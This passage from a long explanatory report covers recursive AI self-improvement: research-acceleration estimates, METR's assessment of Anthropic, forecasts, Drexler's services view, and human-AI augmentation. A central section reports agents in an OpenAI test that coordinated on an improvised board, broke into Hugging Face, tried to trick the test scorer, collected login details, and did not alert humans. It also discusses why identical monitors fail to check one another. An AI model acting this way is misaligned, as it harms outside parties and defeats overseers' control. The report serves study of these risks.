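### Estimates of the returns

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio is easier to estimate. While progress is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs such as staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the ratio about 1, the boundary between progress speeding up and slowing down. But published figures for software progress at the frontier range from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training only, to tenfold a year, for the whole training process, which would put the ratio between 0.8 and 2.1.

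The simple model also assumes that AI research effort grows at exactly the same rate as software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with data from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many AI tests. Raising an AI model's score by one point takes software that is about 15% more efficient, so the feedback sustains itself only if each extra point increases research effort by about 15%.

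Cunningham and colleagues test this on the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, from Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, because people overrate how much AI helps them. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. Two of them, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), call the calibration "very loose" in a note also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

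One reason to expect stronger feedback is that the number of AIs that can do research grows quickly. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the cost of running an AI of a given quality falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends let developers run 25 times as many AI researchers each year, whereas human research effort grows by about 4%. AI research adds little to total effort while it is small, but once it rivals human research, the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate. Part of that growth comes from new chips, so it would be slower with fixed hardware. The extra effort would also strengthen the feedback only if more thinking produces more discoveries, which depends on what else research requires.

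### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI research requires chips for testing ideas as well as for training finished models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If cleverer researchers can make discoveries with fewer or smaller experiments, extra AI labour will keep speeding up research. If every discovery takes a certain amount of experimenting, a company that adds a million AI systems as researchers will still be limited by how many chips it has.

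Economists try to tell these cases apart by looking at how companies change their mix of staff and chips when relative prices change. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu did this for AI companies in 2025, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could find out which case applies by giving its teams random amounts of staff and computing power, though this would be expensive.

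A related dispute is whether better algorithms would keep improving AI if the supply of chips stopped growing. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that better algorithms made the first stage of training 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Many improvements therefore help only in large training runs. Without more chips, researchers might keep inventing algorithms that nobody had the hardware to use. The reply is that researchers looked for such algorithms because their computing power kept growing, and would look for others if that growth stopped.

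AI may also be good at only some parts of the work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks the apples on the lower branches and leaves the higher ones to people. The possible gains are also limited, because a program that already runs at half of its theoretical maximum speed can be made at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which AI quickly exhausts the problems it is good at and then can contribute little until there is progress on the rest.

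METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500, The Decoder reports. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000, which would have paid for enough human work to gain about 4%. The models made only small contributions. The test was hard by design, since people had already found the easy gains, but a frontier developer's own software has been through the same process.

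People are also a bottleneck as long as they direct the work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes Anthropic's study of its own staff, in which AI agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. More capable agents might remove this obstacle by asking fewer questions, but they would still need chips.

### Measurements of AI research automation

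METR also publishes the best-known time horizons. It originally estimated that they doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, a forum post titled *METR Time Horizons* estimated that they had recently been growing about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly shifting computing power into reinforcement learning and can't keep raising its share forever. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a program rewards success.

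Time horizons have since become less useful for judging whether progress is accelerating. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Time horizons also don't measure how much research AI does inside a company.

Anthropic published an index of AI's role in its AI research and development in September 2026. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does everything from identifying the problem to deploying the solution. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the work had reached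 AL5.

According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, grouping them into categories, and having Claude investigate how people carried them out. A separate copy of Claude then assigned the levels. This means Anthropic's own product rated its contribution, and outsiders can't check the ratings. The share of tasks also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

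Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic had earlier relied on staff surveys to judge how far AI could replace its researchers. In a review published in May, METR (2026) advised the company to survey more people, change how it framed the questions and offer finer-grained answer options. METR wrote that the survey and other evidence in Anthropic's original report would not have convinced it that the risk was very low.

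Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive (METR summarises the argument in its list of research notes). That doesn't contradict Anthropic's August judgement, because more productive researchers still share the same chips.

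### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks studying scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

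Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

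The figure depends heavily on how METR analyses the tests. Lorica reports that other methods give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's own warning that the index may exaggerate real improvement because its tasks are easy to check. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

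Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that revealing what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His reason is plausible, but readers have to take METR's word for the most important parts, including its finding that no major bottleneck is likely to slow progress over the next year.

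People still direct the work. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. But employees who used Anthropic's best unreleased model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. They may be exaggerating, but even a true 12-fold gain could make overall progress only 1.7 times as fast if most of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments.

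The doubling in these self-reports matters for the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. If research effort really doubled, and the two models are less than about five index points apart, the gain per point exceeds 15%. Self-reports are too unreliable to establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but they do show that the average gain of 9% per point, measured over 16 points, could be out of date.

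Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, draws a stronger conclusion from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra argues that Anthropic already seems to have passed this point. The company told investors only that it "may imminently" do so. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

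Whether this speedup compounds is uncertain. A single rise from 1 to 1.9 could be the start of a runaway process or a step up to a faster but steady pace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the feedback mathematically, finds that rapid progress can occur without becoming self-amplifying, and that a developer can enter the self-amplifying phase before any acceleration is visible. METR's result is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research at one company, but much weaker evidence of a runaway process.

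### Forecasts and the record of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland later graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and found that its measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In December 2025 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, also moved its forecast for the full automation of coding about three years later than its April forecast, mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

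METR's assessment suggests that this correction went too far. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that progress is now several months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's factor of three by early 2027 applies to algorithms alone, while METR's factor of 1.9 in late 2026 applies to overall capability, which also depends on computing power, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily contradict him. Before the acceleration, software efficiency grew about threefold a year and training compute about 4.5-fold, so software supplied roughly 40% of the combined growth. If AI raised the total pace to 1.7 times its old level through software alone, software progress must have become about 2.7 times as fast. That is close to the scenario's figure for early 2027, though the calculation takes METR's uncertain estimates at face value.

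Few people predicted this. In the spring of 2026, Todd saw signs of an acceleration led by Anthropic but thought it too early to tell (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz adds that outsiders could miss the acceleration because the scores of released models also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, and only the unreleased models rule that out.

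Forecasts about later years are hard to compare because they concern different events:

- In a METR study of August 2025, AI experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%.
- In late 2025, the average expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute put about a 23% chance on a "rapid" scenario for 2030. In that scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms every human software engineer.
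- In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put a 60% chance on there being an AI system by the end of 2028 that could build its own successor without help.

An AI that worked no faster than the people it replaced could meet Clark's condition without tripling the pace of research. Clark, like Amodei, has a commercial interest in such predictions. The two surveys are more independent, but they predate the 2026 measurements, and people asked the same questions today would probably give higher figures. None of these forecasts covers how far ahead the first developer would be.

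### How a lead of months could grow

Suppose one company is four months ahead of its only rival when its AI begins to make research ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made as much progress as would have taken 40 months at the old rate. That is longer than the time between the first version of ChatGPT and the models of late 2025. But the rival is still only four months behind on the calendar, so the lead is decisive only if the leader can do something irreversible in that time. At METR's factor of 1.9, the leader would make less than eight months of ordinary progress in those four months.

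In the growth model, the lead depends on how much harder new ideas become to find. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.3, the first doubling takes six months, and a rival follows the same path four months behind. The leader's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as the rival's when the rival starts, and about ten times as efficient once the leader has completed ten doublings. If β is 0.9 instead, the leader's advantage at that point is only about 7%. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore widens the gap in capability even if the rival stays four months behind, whereas diminishing returns nearly close it. In either case, a rival with enough extra chips could make up the difference.

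This calculation assumes that the rival has to discover everything for itself. But companies sell access to their best models, so a rival's researchers can use them too. Discoveries also spread when staff change jobs, researchers publish, and spies steal. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes how improvements that developers share can make progress self-amplifying across the whole field, even when no single developer could achieve this alone. Research would then accelerate without any developer getting far ahead.

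Secrecy, by contrast, makes it harder for rivals to catch up, because they get no benefit from a developer's best model if it keeps that model for its own researchers. Anthropic has not released the models behind its recent acceleration, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. McCandlish's defence of the redactions suggests he thinks rivals lack some of what Anthropic knows but could use it quickly if they found out.

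Released models have held only small, brief leads over one another. On Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, GPT-4 held first place until Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024. Since then OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all held first place, often for only a few months. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March 2026 the best models from these four companies were within 25 points of one another. Under Arena's scoring system, voters would prefer Anthropic's best model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time, and to the Chinese company DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

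Open-weight models have also followed closely. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they took about three months on average to match the best model on its index, at the lower end of Bengio and colleagues' range. But the gap may be growing. Stanford HAI puts the best closed model 3.3% ahead of the best open-weight one in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024.

These figures are evidence that no developer is far ahead yet, but they are weaker evidence about the future. Voters on Arena mostly judge everyday answers, so two models could tie there and still differ greatly in their ability to do research. The figures also leave out unreleased models and mostly come from a time when people did the research. Cunningham and colleagues warn that, during a self-sustaining acceleration, companies with similar technical skill could end up with very different capabilities.

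Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had earlier described a more even race on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In that scenario, continuous progress leaves perhaps three to ten companies each with its own powerful AI. That scenario fits the record so far, but it requires the companies to speed up at about the same time.

OpenAI also seems to be speeding up its research with AI. Willison (2026) describes a chart from the company in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But spending is a poor measure of results, and METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so outsiders still lack the figures to tell whether the gap in capability between the two companies' unreleased models is widening.

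## Whether many AI agents would act as one

If one developer got far ahead, it would have enough chips to run thousands of copies of its model at once, each with its own task and working memory. People who expect an AI takeover usually treat these copies as a single actor. If the copies ignored or opposed one another, the developer's lead would give power to whoever directed them, and there would be no single AI that could take over.

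### What could unite copies, and what could divide them

Copies of one model have identical trained parameters, so they tend to reason alike, and each can often guess what another would do. But they don't necessarily share an aim. If two copies both want a theorem proved, they have good reason to share the work, because either will be satisfied when the other proves it. If each wants its own proof to get the highest mark, they are rivals. Whether copies would act as one therefore depends partly on whether training and instructions give them an aim about the world or about their own success.

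Even copies of an AI that share an aim need to communicate to divide up a complicated plan. If they can't communicate, they can only predict each other's actions. That might be enough for all of them to refuse the same request, but not for a hundred of them to do different parts of one job.

Systems with different aims, even from different makers, could also cooperate if each expected to gain more from a deal than from a conflict, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the darker ending of *AI 2027*. But each would need some way to check that the others were keeping to the deal.

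Different instructions can set copies of one model against each other, as when they advise opposite sides of a lawsuit. Developers train their models differently, so models from different developers are less likely to share unintended habits. Developers can also make agents compete, or assign some to watch the rest. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1-in-200 chance of reporting a plot to a human, the chance that all of them kept quiet would be about 0.2%. But copies of one model aren't independent. The reasoning that leads one copy to stay silent will probably lead the others to do the same, so a thousand identical monitors may be little better than one.

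### Drexler's case for AI as services

The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known argument against assuming that advanced AI will be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that most writing on the subject pictured AI as a mind pursuing a goal. He proposed looking at what AI systems do, which is perform tasks as services. One system translates, another designs a bridge, and a third looks for faults in the design. Developing new services is itself a service AI can provide, so the systems together could eventually do anything a superintelligence could. AI would still speed up AI research, but through many separate tools in many places, and no system would need to rewrite itself.

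Bostrom claimed that intelligence can serve almost any goal. Drexler drew the reassuring conclusion that a highly intelligent system can therefore have a small goal that ends when the task does. A translation system, for example, may need to know a lot about chemistry, sport and human motives, but it still only translates text.

He also answered an argument from decision theory. According to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. It picks the action a for which

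Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

is largest, where the sum runs over all possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the chance that the action leads to o, and U(o) is how much the agent values it. One might think that a group of such agents must also behave like one big agent with a utility function of its own. Drexler replied that there is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and that rational agents often end up with a result that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Two rivals who both cut prices until neither makes a profit are an example.

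Drexler added that people can consult one member of a group of agents without the others and ask a competitor to check its answer, which they can't do with a single agent. The check works only if the agents don't collude, which he thought developers could easily prevent by using many different systems, giving each only the information it needs, and having them forget one task before starting the next. If several critics examine every proposal, any one of them can expose a deception.

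Some people who worry about takeover believe that superintelligent systems could cooperate without communicating, because each would work out that the others were reasoning in the same way. Drexler replied that such systems would also work out that some of the others had different knowledge and opposing roles, which would make a secret alliance risky. But he also wrote that people could combine AI services into a dangerous agent, and that harmful interactions among services would probably be routine.

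### Replies to Drexler

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) had already given a reason for doubt. A system that chooses its own actions, including what data to collect and what to calculate next, will usually do better than one that only answers questions. Having people approve every step is also slow and expensive. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to turn their tools into agents, even if nobody needs an agent in principle.

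Events have mostly supported Branwen. Developers now sell agents that work for hours with little supervision, and the same model can translate, write software and plan. Drexler had expected separate systems to handle these tasks because that would be more efficient. But his main point was about the scope of a system's task, and a very general model can still do a small job. Developers increasingly want teams of agents to do large, open-ended jobs, which is a bigger problem for his view.

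### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which each AI agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI later reported that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

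OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered one another through a software service they shared and turned it into a message board. By July 13, they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some reached the internet and, from July 11, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

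These agents were still a small minority of those OpenAI had launched. The company found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 unsolved ones, so the agents that ended up there were mostly stuck on tasks they couldn't solve.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had decided that their tasks were impossible and hoped to trick the scoring program into passing them anyway. The early explanation was that they wanted to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions, and quoted an employee of the company who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in gaining shared equipment or login details. Only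 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. These counts come from an AI model's classification, which the investigators had no time to check carefully.

The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would read the record of their work to see whether they had cheated. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat it.

### How far the agents acted as one

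The agents worked together far more closely than strangers would. One gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Agents that were running out of time passed their notes to successors. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances on their own tasks but give the others useful information. One wrote in its reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

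Other agents put their own tasks first. One had planned an experiment for the group but withdrew after estimating that the experiment carried perhaps a 20% risk of making it fail its own task, for a benefit of less than 5%. Agents overwrote each other's work and complained about it. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. After a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message, which the parts of a single mind would hardly need to do.

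Identical parameters explain some of this cooperation, since about 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. But OpenAI had trained the research model to work persistently and to collaborate with other agents. The company thinks this training taught the model to look for collaborators even where nobody had provided a way to contact them. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during one of the model's training runs. The incident is therefore stronger evidence about how copies behave when they have learned to work in teams than about how copies of any model would behave.

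Hardly any agent acted as a check on the others. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few limited what they did. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it considered the plan manipulative, and its colleague obeyed. But across about 1,300 records, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some of those agents noted that they had no obvious way to report anything, though they didn't look for one. It was more common for agents to reason like the one that wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

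Drexler had listed five conditions that make collusion easier, and most of them held in July.

| Drexler's condition | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|
| There are few actors | No, about 1,200 used the board |
| The plan survives if some refuse | Yes, the attack continued without the agent that declined |
| The actors are alike | Yes, nearly all ran on one model |
| They decide repeatedly and can see what others do | Yes, they posted on a shared board for days |
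| They all know these things | Largely, since many realised they were among similar agents |

The incident therefore counts against Drexler's optimism that developers would avoid the conditions that lead to collusion, though it doesn't refute his account of what those conditions are. He expected developers to avoid them partly for practical reasons, but OpenAI had practical reasons to create them. It wanted agents that persist and cooperate, and shared software was convenient.

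The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was, or described their deceptions too charitably.

### How people discovered and stopped it

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. Its agents first left notes for one another during training in May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff who responded found agents using an improvised message board but advised that the test could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI replaced the affected service, which erased the board. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new board running within two days. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood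 how important the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

Early on July 12, most of the agents on the board, including the main organisers of the attack, abruptly stopped. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended their runs but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI didn't get its own alert about suspicious activity on its internal systems until July 19. The next day it found login details that matched those stolen from Hugging Face and stopped the tests. By July 25 it had halted all training and use of the research model.

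The activity that set off the July 19 alert included a separate test with a different internal model. Agents in that test found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain high-level access to OpenAI's systems. Agents can thus build on each other's work without running at the same time, so ending the original runs wasn't enough to undo what they had achieved.

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, and cite a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on unsanctioned behaviour during its cyber tests.

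### Coordination and the aim to rule

The takeover argument requires agents not only to cooperate but also to keep pursuing, at society's expense, an aim that conflicts with human wishes. In July, nearly all the reasons the agents gave related to passing a test. They worked hard to fool an automated scorer but rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Their interest in Hugging Face fell when they found nothing useful there, although many runs had also ended by then. When some of the remaining agents lost access, they decided to wait until the service recovered.

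Two-thirds of the agents in the sample wanted shared equipment or login details, and some wanted to make the whole group more capable. This is a small example of the power-seeking that the takeover argument predicts. An attack can also do serious harm even if the agents behind it have no wish to rule. But governing people is a further step from collecting passwords for a test, and none of the evidence from July shows an agent planning it.

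Agents' behavior also depends on the setting they run in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stresses that the models in the incident were running with reduced safeguards. In early experiments afterward, the company found that its agents could become over a hundred times less likely to break into outside systems when they had the instructions and software that its customers' agents use. If that result holds, instructions can greatly change how copies of a model behave, even though their parameters stay the same. The result is less reassuring about a developer's own research, where the newest models often run without those protections and where, in the takeover scenario, the trouble would start.

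The investigation's terms did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Most of the organisers probably stopped running before they could submit their answers, so nobody saw what they would have done with their access to Hugging Face once they no longer needed it for the test. If they had given it up after passing, it would seem that they had only wanted to cheat on the test. Continuing to expand it would have been much stronger evidence that they had a goal that continued after the test.

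## The argument that people using AI remain the main actors

Since the early years of AI research, some researchers have seen the computer as a partner that makes people more capable. One was J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who wrote *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) and soon afterwards ran the Pentagon's funding of computer research. He compared the partnership he hoped for to that between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. In 1957 he had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, through tasks such as searching for information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know.

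Licklider proposed that computers do the routine work while people set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results. He contrasted this with systems whose designers had tried to automate everything and left people with the tasks that proved too hard to automate. People in such a system help the machine more than it helps them. Someone who spends all day approving an AI's decisions too fast to check them is in that position.

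Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", but conceded that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but said the 15 might be 10 or 500.

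Douglas Engelbart, whose software Hanson later used as an example in his debate with Yudkowsky, described such a partnership in more detail in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He imagined an architect designing a house on a hillside with the help of a computer "clerk". The clerk redraws the building from any angle and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, while the architect decides what to build.

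Engelbart thought that a lack of intelligence rarely limits what people achieve. Someone with a modern brain but without modern tools, language, methods and training could not drive through traffic or request a library book. He therefore wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their tools, and to use each improvement to help make the next. This is a self-improvement loop like Good's, except that a person remains part of it.

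### Three premises

Licklider and Engelbart described a way of working, which does not by itself tell us who will hold power. An argument that people using AI will remain the main actors needs three premises:

1. People with AI achieve more than AI alone for long enough to reshape society.
2. People keep setting the aims.
3. What people gain in capability turns into economic or political influence.

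Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a surgeon who follows a machine's instructions may be indispensable without deciding anything, and the owner of a fully automated factory decides what it makes without doing any of the work.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a version of this argument in his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, which promises everyone a superintelligence that helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasts this with a future in which a central authority directs AI to automate all valuable work and people live on a dole. He is describing what his company wants to sell, and he does not explain how personal capability would give people influence. Influence is partly relative, so if AI makes a tenant and her landlord each ten times as good at negotiating, neither gains an advantage over the other.

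### What a small human share is worth

Suppose people must do a share h of the work in some job, and AI does the rest instantly. Each person's output then rises by a factor of

1 / h

If a consultant's report used to take her 100 hours and now takes her only 10 because AI does the rest, she can write ten reports in the time one used to take. If her share of the work falls to 1%, she can write a hundred. Licklider spent only 15% of his time on real thinking. If he had been able to hand off the rest, he would have got nearly seven times as much done.

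The gain is much smaller where AI does only a minor part of the job. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that coding and debugging made up perhaps a third of software engineers' work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and taking responsibility for it. With h at two-thirds, instant coding would raise output by only half. Narayanan thinks the human parts are growing as coding takes less effort. If they took 20% longer, output would rise by only a quarter.

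The formula also shows why rising productivity doesn't guarantee that people will stay important. Cutting h from 2% to 1% doubles what each person can produce and makes an hour of their work extremely valuable, but when h reaches zero, employers no longer need them at all. Workers' output would rise faster and faster until then, so they could not foresee this from their output alone.

Even before that point, the work may need far fewer people. If h is 1% and customers want ten times as much as before, a tenth of the workforce can meet the demand. Narayanan points out that demand has often grown enough to prevent this. Software employment has risen roughly 10,000-fold since programmers wrote machine code, and the number of radiologists has grown although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that they would soon be almost extinct. But if demand doesn't keep up, people could remain essential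 to the economy while only a few of them help run it.

### Cyborg periods

AI is taking over work at different speeds in different fields. In *Cyborg periods* (2023), Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar divide each field's history into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, though it may help a little. In the cyborg period, people and AI working together outperform either alone. In the AI period, AI is so much better that adding a person barely changes the result or makes it worse.

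In 2023 they placed chess and Go in the AI period, programming and visual art in the cyborg period, and leading a company in the human period. They acknowledge that some fields may never reach the AI period and that others may go straight to it.

The order in which AI changes different fields could matter as much as the dates. If AI helps people negotiate and keep agreements before it automates AI research, they might agree on limits to what AI systems may do. If it automates AI research first, people would face much stronger systems while still relying on the old ways of reaching agreement. If AI gets good early on at spreading ideas, new ideologies could lead governments to nationalise AI laboratories, or persuade people that handing power to AI is virtuous.

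Kulveit and Hadshar think even a brief cyborg period could be decisive, because people would be more powerful than ever before and would still choose which AI systems to deploy. Once AI is clearly stronger, it may be too late to change course. Their account supports augmentation for a time but is compatible with a takeover afterwards. By the test this reference uses, a cyborg period in AI research that lasted beyond 2036 would be good evidence for augmentation, but if it ended in 2028, something else could decide the outcome in the eight years before 2036.

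### What happened in chess

Chess is the clearest case of a field that has passed through all three periods. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. In 2005 a website held a tournament open to any combination of people and machines, and two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers to win it. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing the machines and concluded that a good working method could matter more than either a strong player or a strong computer.

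As chess programs have improved, people have come to disagree about whether a human partner adds anything. In the discussion beneath *Cyborg periods*, one reader argues that a team of a person and a program can never be weaker than the program alone, since the person can always play the move it suggests. The reply is that a person who always does this contributes nothing, and that anyone who tries to contribute has to know when the program is wrong. If a player's own move is worse than the program's in 999 cases out of 1,000, and she can't tell which case is the exception, she will lose games by overruling the program.

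A more practical test in the same discussion is to give someone $1,000 to get the best possible result and see how they divide it between human labour and computing. If they would spend it all on computing, the field has entered its AI period, even if a person could in theory still help. This test also works outside chess and, unlike a simple contest, which shows only who won, it would show a gradual decline in people's contribution.

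Teams of people and computers were thus the strongest chess players for a time, but that period probably ended within two decades of Kasparov's defeat. In his lecture slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that most tasks are unlike chess. Chess has fixed rules, an undisputed winner, and positions that reward extensive calculation. Running a hospital has none of these, and the people who judge the result disagree about what they want. The cyborg period is therefore less likely to end quickly in such work, though it could still end eventually.

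### Experiments with people, AI and teams

Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, such as spotting fake reviews, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising.

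Those experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and most of them tested systems that gave a person a single prediction, so they provide little evidence about agents that write software for hours. But the pattern matches what happened in chess. A person improves on a stronger system only by recognising its mistakes, and that becomes harder as the mistakes become rarer.

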